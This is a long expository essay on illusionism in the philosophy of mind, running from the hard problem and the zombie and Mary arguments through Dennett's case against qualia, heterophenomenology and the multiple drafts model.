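# Illusionism about Consciousness: Denying Phenomenal Experience and Explaining Why It Seems Real

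## The hard problem and the three kinds of answer to it

Illusionism is a position in the philosophy of mind. Its supporters accept that people see, hear and suffer, and that people can report doing so. They deny that these states have the felt qualities people ordinarily think they have, such as the redness of seeing a tomato or the awfulness of a pain, and they try to explain scientifically why the states seem to have them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett is the best-known defender. Keith Frankish proposed the name in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) for a family of views that had gone by several others. Illusionism is an answer to an older puzzle, how experience can belong to a physical world at all, and it makes little sense without it.

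### What it is like

Discussions of the puzzle usually begin with a phrase from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel. In *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?*, Nagel (1974) wrote that an organism has conscious states if "there is something that it is like to be that organism". The phrase refers to how things are for the organism itself, not to what being that organism resembles. Most bats find their way by sonar, sending out high-pitched shrieks and picking up the echoes, which is unlike any human sense. A zoologist can learn how the bat's brain matches echo to shriek, and anyone can try to imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic. Neither shows how it is for a bat to be a bat, because human imagination draws only on human experience.

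Nagel's worry was about physicalism, the view that everything that exists is ultimately physical. Scientists explain lightning by setting aside how it looks to humans and describing it in terms that a sightless Martian could understand. This works because lightning is distinct from how it looks. An experience does not seem to be distinct from how it is for its subject, so a description that leaves out the subject's point of view appears to leave out the experience as well. Nagel concluded that nobody yet had any conception of how physicalism could be true, not that it was false.

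Philosophers call this felt side of experience phenomenal consciousness, and they call a particular felt quality a phenomenal property or a quale (plural qualia). They contrast phenomenal consciousness with functional notions of mind, which identify a state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Pain in the functional sense is whatever state injury tends to produce and which then leads to wincing, complaint and efforts to make it stop. Most people's idea of pain seems to also include how pain feels. Nagel argued that no functional account could capture this feeling, since the same account might be true of a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but thought that nobody could find this out merely by analysing the concept of experience.

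### The easy problems and the hard one

Two decades later the Australian philosopher David Chalmers used this contrast to split the study of consciousness in two. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he observed that the word "consciousness" covers many different things. Some are abilities or conditions that science knows how to approach, such as telling stimuli apart, pulling information together, reporting one's own mental states, directing attention, controlling behaviour, and being awake rather than asleep. Chalmers called explaining these the easy problems, though he expected them to take a century or two of difficult empirical work. They are easy in the sense that we know what a solution would look like. Once we find the neural or computational mechanism that does the job, nothing remains to explain.

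The hard problem is the problem of explaining why and how physical processes give rise to phenomenal consciousness. Even if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, it would still seem reasonable to ask why that processing comes with any feeling. Chalmers contrasts this question with one about genes. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how DNA is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", since being a gene just is doing that job. Someone who asks why the brain's processing is experienced does not seem to be making a similar mistake.

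Chalmers applied the same test to theories of the day. Francis Crick and Christof Koch had suggested that neural oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness, partly because these oscillations might bind separate pieces of information, such as an object's colour and shape, into a single whole. If they were right, they had explained binding, but not why it should feel like anything. The dispute over illusionism is about whether that further question is a good one.

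### Three arguments against physicalism

The American philosopher Joseph Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, compared two statements: heat is the motion of molecules, and pain is the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre). Leaving aside the sensation of warmth, the statement about heat explains everything there is to explain. People knew heat as whatever makes the mercury in thermometers expand and some gases rise, and physics shows how moving molecules do these things. The statement about pain explains how a sharp object leads to avoidance, by exciting nerve endings that excite the C-fibres. It does not explain why any of this should feel the way pain feels, since nothing about C-fibre firing makes it a better fit for that feeling than for some other one. Levine called this an explanatory gap, but held that physicalism may still be true.

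Chalmers gives a bolder version in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002). He argues that physical accounts explain at most structure and function, and that explaining these is not enough to explain consciousness, so no physical account can explain it. Anyone who accepts this and also believes that whatever can't be explained physically isn't physical must give up physicalism.

The argument from zombies goes by way of imagination. A zombie, in this literature, is an imagined physical duplicate of a person, the same molecule for molecule and indistinguishable in behaviour, that lacks phenomenal consciousness. In its simplest form Chalmers's argument has four steps:

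1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is not physical.
4. So consciousness is not physical.

"Conceivable" here means that a person can imagine zombies coherently and finds no contradiction even on reflection. "Metaphysically possible" means that there could have been zombies, perhaps in a universe with other laws of nature. Chalmers thinks zombies probably do not exist in our universe and probably could not. The third step follows from what physicalists have to believe. Let P stand for all the microphysical truths about the universe, and Q for some truth about experience, such as that a certain person is in pain. If physicalism is true, P necessitates Q, meaning that there could not be a world in which P holds and Q does not. A zombie world would be such a world. Chalmers borrows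 an image from the philosopher Saul Kripke to explain this. If God could have made a zombie world, then after creating all the physical processes, God still had to do something more to bring about consciousness.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the case of Mary in 1982. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, her knowledge includes completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and functional facts that follow from them. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. If she does, then some facts are not physical, because she already knew all the physical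 ones. Jackson restated the case in *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), stressing that physicalism is a strong thesis. It holds that the world is entirely physical, so complete physical knowledge would have to be complete knowledge.

Jackson, once an opponent of physicalism, has defended it since the late 1990s. His *Mind and Illusion* presents the debate as a clash between strong intuitions that suggest any purely physical account is incomplete and scientific findings that strongly favour physicalism.

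All three arguments move from a gap in what people can explain, conceive or deduce to a gap in the world, and physicalists reject them at different steps. Some, as Chalmers notes, deny any gap in understanding. They hold that zombies are inconceivable on reflection and that Mary gains at most a new ability. Others accept that the gap will never close but deny that this shows anything about what exists. Still others expect the gap to close as knowledge advances.

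Levine's argument grew out of one of Kripke's, which contains the point that matters most for illusionism. It can seem that heat might have turned out to be something other than moving molecules. That impression is easy to explain away, because one is really imagining some other phenomenon that affects the senses as heat does. Kripke argued that the same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Illusionists think that even pain can differ from how it seems.

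### Accept, explain or deny

Frankish sorts the possible answers by comparing them to three responses to apparent psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought alone. One response is to accept that it happens and revise physics to include unknown psychic forces. Another is to accept that it happens and argue that known forces, perhaps electromagnetism, explain it. The third is to deny that it happens and look for the trick.

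Radical realists think that phenomenal properties are real and that science cannot accommodate them without radical innovation. According to Frankish, this group includes dualists, who hold that the mind involves something non-physical; neutral monists, who hold that mind and matter both derive from something more basic; mysterians, who suspect that the link between brain and experience is beyond human understanding; and theorists who look to new physics. A radical realist can therefore still be an unorthodox physicalist.

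Conservative realists also take phenomenal properties to be real, but expect cognitive science, or a modest extension of it, to explain them. Most physicalist theories of consciousness are conservative realist. Frankish also puts weak illusionism in this group, since it holds that felt qualities exist and that people are wrong only about some of their features, for example in thinking them private or impossible to describe. The unqualified term "illusionism" refers to the stronger claim that nothing has felt qualities.

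Illusionists agree with the radicals about how strange phenomenal properties would be, and with the conservatives about leaving science much as it is, because they think these properties do not exist. They can also concede much of the arguments about zombies and Mary, and allow that felt qualities might be non-physical if there were any. But they must explain why phenomenal consciousness seems to exist, and so vividly, if it does not. Frankish calls this the illusion problem. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) presents a related but more neutral problem, the meta-problem, which is to explain why people think there is a hard problem.

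The three positions are easier to compare using the example of a toothache. Ann has a decayed molar. Nerves in the tooth fire, signals reach her brain, and she loses focus on her work, presses a hand to her jaw, tells a colleague that her tooth is throbbing, and calls the dentist. Proponents of all three positions agree that all of this happens.

Radical realists hold that there is also the throb as Ann feels it, which a complete science of nerves, brain and behaviour would leave unexplained. They think explaining it would require something new at the most basic level, such as fundamental laws linking kinds of brain state to kinds of feeling.

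A conservative realist agrees that Ann feels a throb and identifies it with something physical, perhaps a brain state that represents damage to the molar. On this view, if the throb seems simple and indescribable to her, she is mistaken about a real feeling.

An illusionist holds that Ann's brain registers the damage, its location and its severity, and that this causes distress and an urge to make it stop. Introspection, her capacity to track her own mental states, detects all this only in part and represents it as one simple, awful feel, which on this view nothing actually has. Ann is not pretending, and she has good reason to ring the dentist. Frankish adds that the inner representation that misleads her must not have a felt quality of its own, or the hard problem would arise again for that representation.

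This condition strains the comparison with psychokinesis. People who watch a conjuror have ordinary visual experiences and draw a false conclusion from them. Ann's case requires a false appearance of feeling that involves no feeling, which many philosophers find hard to make sense of.

### How philosophers divide

In 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers completed a survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62.4 per cent of the 998 who answered the question on the hard problem of consciousness accept or lean towards the view that there is one, and 29.8 per cent accept or lean towards the view that there is not. On the mind in general, 51.9 per cent favour physicalism and 32.1 per cent reject it. On zombies, the largest group (36.5 per cent) thinks they are conceivable but not possible, and so rejects the second step of Chalmers's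 argument. Another 24.4 per cent think zombies are possible, and 16.4 per cent think they are inconceivable.

A separate question offered five theories of consciousness. The 1,020 people who answered could endorse more than one.

| Theory | Accept or lean towards | Endorse this theory alone |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism (conscious states are functional states) | 33.0% | 29.5% |
| Dualism | 22.0% | 20.0% |
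| Identity theory (conscious states are brain states) | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Panpsychism (consciousness is present throughout nature) | 7.5% | 6.1% |
| Eliminativism (there is no such thing as consciousness) | 4.5% | 3.8% |

The remaining 29.1 per cent gave some other answer or a combination.

Eliminativism is the closest of these to illusionism, and 4.5 per cent fits Chalmers's remark that only a small minority of theorists are illusionists. The figure is a rough guide at best, because some illusionists may have passed over that answer for the reason Frankish avoids the word "eliminativism", which is that it suggests talk of phenomenal properties has no use. Most of those who see no hard problem are not eliminativists, since about 297 people denied the problem and only about 46 chose eliminativism. Many of the others are presumably functionalists. Some functionalists think that "conscious"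 just means having certain capacities for access, report and control, and that there is no further felt quality to account for. Chalmers thinks they differ from eliminativists only in terminology. The PhilPapers survey did not measure how many of the 33 per cent are functionalists of that kind.

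## Earlier eliminativists and Dennett's case against qualia

Philosophers were already arguing in the 1950s and 1960s over whether felt qualities do not exist or do exist but have been misdescribed. Several held that sensations are nothing more than brain processes, and they then had to explain whether sensations still exist on that view.

### After-images and demons

In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), the British philosopher U. T. Place tried to remove one obstacle to this view. Someone who stares at a red patch and then looks at a white wall sees a green after-image. Nothing on the wall or in the brain is green, so if the person is describing an inner object that is literally green, that object has no place in physics. Place thought this reasoning committed what he called the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that people who describe how things look or feel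 are describing items on a sort of internal cinema screen. He argued that we learn to recognise the colours of things around us before we learn to talk about our experiences, and that we describe the experiences by reference to those things. To call the after-image green is to say that one is having the sort of experience one normally has when looking at a patch of green light, which can be true even if no green thing exists.

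Place did not deny that there are experiences. He expected them to turn out to be brain processes, as lightning turned out to be a motion of electric charges. But illusionists rely on his point that "it seems green to me" does not imply that anything, even something inner, is green. A realist will still say that having a green after-image is the same sort of experience as seeing a green light because the two feel alike. Place would answer that the same sort of brain process occurs in both cases and leads people to give the same description.

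The Austrian philosopher Paul Feyerabend went further in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, he thought common sense sees the mind as essentially non-physical, so if any form of physicalism is true, mental states as common sense understands them do not exist. Illusionists now reason similarly about felt qualities.

In *Mind-Body Identity, Privacy, and Categories* (1965), Richard Rorty compared sensations with demons. He imagined a tribe who believe that a different demon causes each kind of illness. After eating sacred mushrooms, the witch-doctors see the demons beside the patients. Visitors explain that germs cause disease and that the mushrooms cause hallucinations. A witch-doctor replies that this shows only that demons are present wherever germs are, and that mushrooms sometimes make people see things that aren't there. Rorty thought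 the visitors' one good remaining answer was that medicine is simpler without demons. Anyone who still believes in demons must explain why only witch-doctors can see them and why germs cannot cause disease on their own.

Rorty suggested that sensations might go the same way. If brain science came to explain everything that people now explain by mentioning sensations, a scientist could tell a patient that "I'm in pain" had always been a report of certain nerve fibres firing, and that it would be simpler to say so. Rorty did not expect people to take this advice, because giving up the word "pain" would be so inconvenient that only a fanatical materialist would bother, just as nobody would give up "table" to talk about clouds of molecules. He claimed only that people could stop talking about pain and still describe and predict as well as before.

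Rorty's table example is a problem for his view, because tables exist. He replied that convenience is the only relevant difference between tables and demons, which makes the existence of pain depend partly on how inconvenient it would be to stop mentioning it. Critics also asked whether he was denying that sensations exist or identifying them with brain processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seemed to do both. William Lycan and George Pappas argued in 1972 that the two claims are incompatible. The view is eliminative if "pain" refers to nothing, but an ordinary identity theory if it refers to a brain state.

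Rorty noticed another difference between demons and sensations, which illusionists have had to deal with ever since. Visitors who deny that demons exist can tell the witch-doctors that they were reporting hallucinations. Rorty called the mind a "great dumping-ground of out-dated entities", but someone who doubts that there are sensations cannot move them there, because they are already classed as mental. Rorty therefore had to say that people have been reporting their own brain processes all their lives without knowing it.

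James Cornman coined the term "eliminative materialism" in 1968 while discussing Rorty, but many philosophers now connect it with Paul and Patricia Churchland, whose main target is beliefs and desires. The Churchlands treat everyday psychology as a theory, with rules such as "people tend to do what they believe will best get them what they want." They argue that this theory is so wrong about the brain that a mature science will have no use for beliefs. They are more conservative about sensations, which they expect neuroscience to identify with brain states. Dennett's position is nearly the reverse. He rejects qualia but keeps beliefs, which he needs because he explains why there seem to be qualia in terms of what people believe and judge. The label is still disputed. Serdal Tümkaya argued in 2026 that eliminativists' own writings do not contain the commitments that William Ramsey, who wrote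 the Stanford entry, ascribes to them.

### Four features of a quale

In 1960, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine suggested that people might talk about bodily states instead of mental ones. A joke dictionary of philosophers' names defines "to quine" as resolutely denying the existence or importance of something real or significant. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) seriously proposed to quine qualia.

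Dennett accepted that conscious experience is real and has properties. When milk tastes sour to someone, something going on in that person makes it taste sour and not sweet. But he denied that any such property has the special features philosophers have attributed to qualia, and he focused on four traditional ones. On the traditional view, qualia are ineffable, because no description can tell another person exactly how the milk tastes. They are intrinsic, meaning that the taste has its character apart from its causes and effects, and seems to have no parts that one could describe. They are private, because any test of behaviour or physiology would miss the taste itself. Finally, the person who has them apprehends them directly, and so seems to know them better than anything else.

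Dennett thought formal arguments were useless against an idea as vague as qualia. Instead, he used fifteen short thought experiments, which he called intuition pumps, to show that people's own intuitions about tastes and colours are inconsistent.

Several of Dennett's thought experiments concern a puzzle that goes back to John Locke, about whether two people who both call grass green might see different colours. They learned the word by looking at the same things, so nothing they say would reveal the difference. Dennett imagines a machine that feeds one person's visual experience into another person's brain. The receiver reports a yellow sky and red grass. A technician then turns the plug upside down, and the receiver reports a blue sky and green grass. Nobody can tell which way the plug should go, because the only way to calibrate the machine is to make the two people's reports agree.

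Some philosophers hoped to avoid this problem by putting both sets of colours into one life. You wake up to find that the grass is red and the sky yellow, and nobody else notices anything odd. It seems that a neurosurgeon has inverted your qualia overnight, and that you can tell. But Dennett points out that the surgeon could have produced this result in two ways. The surgeon could have crossed the channels from your eyes, so that the colours you see today really differ from yesterday's. Or the surgeon could have left those channels alone and altered the memory links you use to compare today's colours with earlier ones, in which case the colours are the same and your reaction to them has changed. You would be equally astonished either way, and nothing in your experience would favour one explanation over the other. Memory links you to yesterday's colours much as the cable links the two people.

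### Coffee and beer

Chase and Sanborn are coffee tasters at Maxwell House, where their job is to keep the flavour the same from year to year. Both loved the coffee when they started, and neither likes it now. Chase, after six years there, says the coffee tastes the same as it always did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards have not changed and he would still love the old taste, but the coffee no longer gives it to him because something has gone wrong with his taste buds or a later part of his perceptual machinery.

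A realist about qualia will say that either the taste or the man's reaction to it could have changed, and that each man could be wrong about which one did. The taste might have drifted so slowly that Chase never noticed. Sanborn might be misremembering, like an adult who revisits a childhood classroom and finds the desks much smaller than they seemed then.

Dennett allows that tests could settle extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee twice within a few minutes in a blind tasting, there is little reason to trust his claim about the last six years. But any test based on what Chase says or does reflects only the combined result of the taste and his reaction to it, and so does his own opinion.

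To show that physiology has limits here too, Dennett imagines that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty. Chase gradually adapts until he again calls sugar sweet and behaves exactly as he did before. His brain may have restored the old tastes, or the tastes may still be wrong and his memory of the old ones may have shifted to match. Dennett argues that even a detailed account of the adaptation would leave this open, because it would not show where qualia arise between tasting something and reporting the taste. Chase cannot tell either. His belief that his qualia have stayed the same is no better than a hunch that a room has stayed at the same temperature, and someone with instruments might know better. So he does not apprehend his qualia directly in the way the traditional view holds.

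A realist can avoid this result by refusing to separate the taste from the reaction. Chase's wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. Experienced beer drinkers often talk this way too. Though people call beer an acquired taste, these drinkers may say that nobody could like the flavour of the first sip, and that beer now tastes different to them. If they are right, nobody acquires a liking for that first flavour. But if liking a taste is part of the taste, then the taste depends on the drinker's attitudes and is not intrinsic.

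This choice is central to Dennett's case. If the taste is separate from Chase's reactions, he has no special access to it. If it includes them, he can be confident that it has changed, but the change is in a relation between him and the coffee, which a functional theory can describe. The beer drinker's story does not by itself rule out intrinsic tastes, though, because years of drinking might cause beer to produce a new intrinsic taste, which the drinker then likes. Dennett needs the stronger claim that the liking is part of the taste, which he presents as something a realist may or may not admit. A realist who does not admit it must still explain how Chase could know whether the taste has changed.

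Dennett also describes real patients who had lost some abilities but kept others that normally go with them. One could not name the colours he saw or pick out a colour when he heard its name, yet he sorted colours without error and was unaware that anything was wrong. Another woke one morning in 1977 to find that colours looked "drained out", and she had to ask her husband what to wear. Whether the first patient had lost his colour qualia depends on whether naming, sorting or complaining is the sign of a quale, and Dennett found that philosophers gave confident and conflicting answers.

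In *Sweet Dreams* (2005) Dennett added an imaginary patient, Mr Clapgras, who wakes up to a world that looks disgusting. He still names and matches every colour correctly, but his feelings about colours have reversed. Blue now affects him as yellow used to, and food revolts him unless he eats in the dark. A scientist tells him that his qualia have inverted, and Clapgras has no idea whether to believe it. His qualia seem to have changed if qualia are what make life worth living, as the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars once told Dennett, but not if they are what people use to recognise colours.

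Dennett still had to explain why qualia seem so real. To explain why they seem ineffable, he uses the example of the spies Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, who tore a Jell-O box in two so that their contacts could identify each other by matching the halves. The torn edge is so intricate that the only practical way to say what shape fits it is to hold up the other half. Dennett suggests that our senses respond to properties just as intricate, and that all we can say of such a property is that it is the one we are detecting now. On this view, experience could in principle be described, although doing so is hard in practice.

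Dennett adds an experiment that anyone with a guitar can try. The open bass string sounds like one simple, indefinably guitar-like note. If you pluck it again while lightly touching it at the octave fret, you hear a higher, purer tone. If you then pluck the open string once more, you can hear that tone inside the note. The first note had the same complexity, which let you tell the guitar from a harpsichord, but you could not yet pick out the tone within it.

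### The cabinet door

The coffee tasters have to remember how things were six years ago, but in *Sweet Dreams* Dennett used a case in which the change happens repeatedly in front of the subject. Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark published an experiment in 1997 in which people watched two nearly identical photographs alternate. Each appeared for 250 milliseconds, separated by a 290-millisecond blank screen. Viewers often took twenty or thirty seconds to find the difference, a phenomenon psychologists call change blindness. One pair shows a kitchen in which a cabinet door switches between white and brown. Dennett would show it to an audience, eventually point out the door, and ask whether their colour qualia for that region had been changing before they noticed.

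A viewer might naturally answer yes, since the light-sensitive cells in the eye certainly responded differently each time the picture changed. That answer implies that large, sudden changes in qualia can happen dozens of times without the viewer knowing, and that a scientist might be a better judge of them than the viewer.

A viewer who answers no, because nothing seemed to change, keeps this authority. But qualia then change only when their owner thinks they do, which makes them a product of judgement and not intrinsic. This answer also undermines the argument from zombies, because a zombie would also miss the door and then notice it, and its judgements about its own qualia would have as good a claim to settle the matter. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, uses the example of a car that turns from red to green, and adds that this answer reverses the order of explanation.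 Colour qualia were supposed to explain how we notice colours, so a change in them cannot depend on our noticing it.

The remaining answer is "I don't know". Some people give it because they realise they never knew exactly what they meant by "qualia", which is what Dennett thinks everyone should conclude. Others insist that they know what they mean but cannot tell in this case. If they add that science cannot tell either, their qualia are inaccessible from both the first-person and the third-person perspective.

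Dennett reports that each of the three answers has supporters, who are surprised to learn that the other answers have any. This informal finding shows less than he thinks. He compares the flaw in the concept of qualia to the flaw physicists found in the concept of weight when they first distinguished weight from mass. But physicists went on believing in weight. People can disagree about how a word applies to a case they had never imagined, even when the word refers to something real.

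### What a realist can say back

The obvious reply is that people can be wrong about their qualia, as they can about most things, and that qualia exist all the same. In 1988 Dennett knew of no one who still held that people cannot be wrong in a case like Chase's. His objection is that if scientists can confirm what people say about their qualia, they can also refute it. If a brain scan shows that a viewer's qualia held steady when she says they flickered, she is mistaken. Qualia would then be something like a fever, which a thermometer detects more reliably than the person who has it.

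This counts against radical realists, who need a property that outside investigation is bound to miss. Conservative realists may accept it, since they already wanted felt qualities to be physical. Dennett's remaining disagreement with them is largely about the word. He thinks that keeping "qualia" as a name for some property of the brain would be as misleading as keeping "*élan vital*", the old name for a supposed life force, as a name for DNA. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett compared the debate to a kite string so badly tangled that it is cheaper to buy a new one.

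A realist can concede that Chase may be wrong about the last six years but insist that he knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett replies with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark about a man who says he knows how tall he is and lays his hand on top of his head to prove it. If nothing follows from what Chase knows, not even whether he is in Sanborn's position, it is hard to see what he is claiming to know.

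The cabinet door does not refute this realist either. Noticing a change requires comparison, and a viewer might be aware of a white door and, half a second later, of a brown one without comparing them. She would miss the change in her experience but still be right about how it was at each moment. Dennett's response comes in his discussion of the psychologist Stephen Palmer, who conceded that experiments on a single person can reveal a change in experience but not what it changed from or to. Dennett says the person is no better off than the experimenter, because people have access only to relations between their experiences, which a functional theory can describe. The realist will say that a door's looking white is not a relation, and Dennett answers that this is the assumption he is questioning. The two sides disagree about whether being aware of white involves anything beyond how one sorts,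 compares and reacts to it, and change blindness cannot settle that.

Another reply is that there may be a fact even if no one can tell what it is. Perhaps Chase's taste really did drift, though neither he nor anyone else will ever know. Dennett, who described his argument as a stronger form of the "verificationist" one, asks why there must be a fact. People who wear spectacles that invert their view adapt within days. Have they turned their visual field the right way up again, or have they adjusted everything else to an upside-down one? He thinks few people would insist that this question must have an answer, and he sees no reason to treat tastes and colours differently.

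By the time of *Sweet Dreams*, Dennett was willing to grant the realist more. He does not contest that there may be facts about experience like the fact of whether any of the gold in his teeth once belonged to Julius Caesar, which science will probably never discover. So his argument does not prove that intrinsic qualities are impossible. But the usual reason for believing in them was that each of us is directly aware of our own, and that reason does not support belief in a quality its owner cannot detect.

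Finally, some philosophers protest that they never believed in anything as exotic as the qualia Dennett denies. Sydney Shoemaker defined qualia as the qualitative or phenomenal features that make experiences resemble and differ from one another. Dennett asks what "phenomenal" adds. Some of his visual experiences are alike in making him think about going to bed, and he can tell this by introspection, but nobody would call that shared feature a quale. He suspects that anyone who tries to explain why not will again appeal to ineffable, private and directly apprehended qualities. Shoemaker later wrote, reluctantly, that he would reject the standard conception of qualia if he had to choose between it and the functionalist account of how experiences resemble each other.

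## Heterophenomenology: studying experience from the third person

If people can be wrong about their own experiences of taste and colour, as Dennett argued, psychologists cannot simply take their word for what their experiences are like. But a psychologist who ignores what people say often cannot learn that someone is in pain or sees an after-image. Psychologists had tried both approaches long before Dennett. Max Velmans's *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology* (2007) describes how Wilhelm Wundt and later researchers trained subjects to report the elementary sensations that made up their experiences. Oswald Külpe's laboratory counted fewer than 12,000 sensations and Edward Titchener's more than 44,000, apparently because the two had trained their subjects differently, and nobody had a good way to tell which count was right. In 1913 John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, concluded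 that psychologists should stop referring to consciousness and study behaviour instead.

In 1982 Dennett proposed a middle course, which he called heterophenomenology, and he defended it for decades. A phenomenology, in this sense, is a description of how things seem to someone, which an investigator compiles before having any theory of why they seem that way. The prefix "hetero" means that the investigator is describing another person.

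### From noises to beliefs

The experimenter first records what the subject does, including the subject's vocal sounds. Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, counts only the uninterpreted utterances as raw data. The experimenter then interprets the sounds as speech acts, such as reports, questions and corrections. A button press can also be a speech act if the experimenter and subject have agreed that it means "I see it now". To interpret the sounds, the experimenter has to assume that the subject means something by them, but doesn't have to assume anything else about what is going on inside the subject.

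The experimenter infers the subject's beliefs about her own experience from her speech acts. Dennett calls the resulting catalogue of beliefs her heterophenomenological world, and compares compiling it to reading a novel. Readers can describe Sherlock Holmes's London in detail, and correct each other about it, without asking whether any of it happened.

Dennett admits that this way of listening to people is a little creepy. In his example, someone bursts into his laboratory to warn him that the building is on fire, and he writes down that the subject believes this and asks what it is like to believe it. A subject has complete authority over how things seem to her, but none over what is happening in her. If she says that part of her experience is impossible to describe, the experimenter records that as another of her beliefs. Scientists may later find that she is right and explain why she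 can't describe it, or find that she is wrong and explain why she thinks so.

Once the catalogue is complete, the experimenter asks what in the brain produces these beliefs and whether they are true. In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett illustrated this method with anthropologists studying a tribe that believes in a forest god called Feenoman. The anthropologists can ask the believers what Feenoman looks like, what he does and what he wants, until they have a full description of him. They can do this without either believing or denying that he exists. The believers are the only authority on what belongs in the description, but they have no special authority on whether anything fits it.

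The anthropologists can then search the forest. If they find a man living there who has done most of the good deeds in the stories, they could reasonably say that the tribe has been talking about him all along, though he is no god. If they find nobody, they will conclude that there is no Feenoman and look for another explanation of the belief. Dennett proposes to treat reports of experience the same way. If some process in a subject's brain has enough of the features she ascribes to her experience, she was talking about that process without knowing it. If no process has enough of them, she was sincere but mistaken.

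### A spot that changes colour on the way

When two small spots of light flash one after the other a short distance apart, people see a single spot move from the first position to the second. Psychologists call this illusion phi, and cinema depends on it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots were different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this in a study published in 1976. A red spot came on, followed 200 milliseconds later by a green one. From the first trial, subjects reported that one spot moved across and abruptly turned from red to green on the way. Kolers also had them place a pointer, as soon as they could afterwards, where they had seen the colour change.

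This is puzzling because the spot seems to turn green before it reaches the place where the green light comes on. Green light cannot affect the brain before it enters the eye, so the brain must produce the apparent colour change after the green flash.

A heterophenomenologist records that, according to the subject, a spot moved and changed colour midway. This record does not imply that anything in the brain moved or turned green. The researcher must still explain how the subject came to believe that the spot did. Dennett and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne compared two explanations in *Time and the Observer* (1992).

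Dennett and Kinsbourne called one of these explanations Stalinesque, after Stalin's show trials, which really took place but followed a script. On this explanation, the brain holds the red flash back from consciousness, much as a broadcaster delays a live programme by a few seconds so that a censor can cut the swearing. Once the green flash arrives, an unconscious process adds the missing movement, and the edited sequence becomes conscious. The subject really experiences a moving spot and remembers it correctly.

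The other explanation takes its name from George Orwell's *1984*, in which the Ministry of Truth rewrites old records. On the Orwellian explanation, the subject is conscious of a still red spot and then of a still green one. A fraction of a second later, before she can speak, a false memory of a moving spot replaces the true one, so her honest report of what she experienced is wrong.

A reaction-time test may not settle the matter. If an experimenter told subjects to press a button as soon as they experienced a red spot, Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that they would press it about equally fast whether or not a green spot followed. This appears to favour the Orwellian explanation, because on the Stalinesque one subjects cannot be conscious of the red spot until at least 200 milliseconds after it appears, and human reactions are too quick to allow for that delay. But a defender of the Stalinesque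 explanation can say that the red spot triggered the button press unconsciously, and that the subject became conscious of the spot only later.

| | Orwellian | Stalinesque |
|---|---|---|
| What the subject consciously saw | A still red spot, then a still green spot | One spot that moved and changed colour |
| Her later report | Honest but false | Honest and true |
| Her quick button press | A response to her conscious experience of red | An unconscious response to the red light |

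The subject cannot help decide between the explanations either, because she would say and believe the same things on both and nothing in her experience would favour one. The two theorists can even agree about where and when in the brain the false movement arises. They disagree only about whether that point comes before or after consciousness, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "a difference that makes no difference".

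Dennett and Kinsbourne do not think this holds at every scale. If on Monday a surgeon added a woman in a hat to your memory of Sunday's party, you plainly did not experience her on Sunday. Dennett and Kinsbourne also accept that an experience is different when people can tell it apart from the usual one, as they can when the gap between the flashes is somewhat longer. People then report a still red spot, then a green one, and then a feeling that the spot must have moved.

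### The Cartesian Theatre and multiple drafts

According to Dennett and Kinsbourne, people think that one of the two explanations must be right because they picture a place in the brain where everything comes together for an observer to see. Descartes thought that signals from the senses passed to an immaterial mind in the pineal gland. Most scientists no longer believe in an immaterial mind, but many still reason as if the brain had such a centre, which Dennett calls the Cartesian Theatre. If it existed, the false movement would have been added to the sequence either before the sequence reached the centre, as in the Stalinesque explanation, or afterwards, as in the Orwellian one.

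Nothing in the anatomy of the brain looks like such a centre. Different areas respond to a thing's location, shape, colour and motion at different times. An inner observer would also need explaining, perhaps by another observer inside it. Dennett later pointed out that surgeons might have found a control room in the head with a tiny agent sitting in it, as in the film *Men in Black*, but they did not.

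Dennett and Kinsbourne propose the multiple drafts model in place of the theatre. Processes all over the brain detect features and interpret them, and later processes revise the results. Once a process has detected a feature, the brain doesn't have to detect it again for a central audience. Many partial and conflicting versions of events exist at once, and which of them a person reports depends partly on when someone asks. Dennett and Kinsbourne compare these versions to drafts of a text that an author circulates by email and keeps correcting. If most of the people who matter read an early draft, picking one draft as the published version is arbitrary.

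On this model, the brain only needs to conclude that the spot moved and changed colour, and make that conclusion available for speech and memory. It does not need to produce the missing frames between red and green. Dennett and Kinsbourne illustrate this with the Battle of New Orleans, which British troops fought in January 1815, fifteen days after a peace treaty was signed in Belgium. A commander in Calcutta might have received a letter about the battle before one about the treaty. Because the letters were dated, he could work out that the treaty came first without rereading them in order. The brain can likewise represent one event as earlier than another without representing it first.

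Several philosophers, including Ned Block and Michael Tye, replied that nobody believes in the Cartesian Theatre. Dennett and Kinsbourne (1992) answered in *Escape from the Cartesian Theater* that even people who explicitly reject it often still accept its consequences, above all the belief that each content must become conscious at an exact moment.

### Is there a fact nobody could find?

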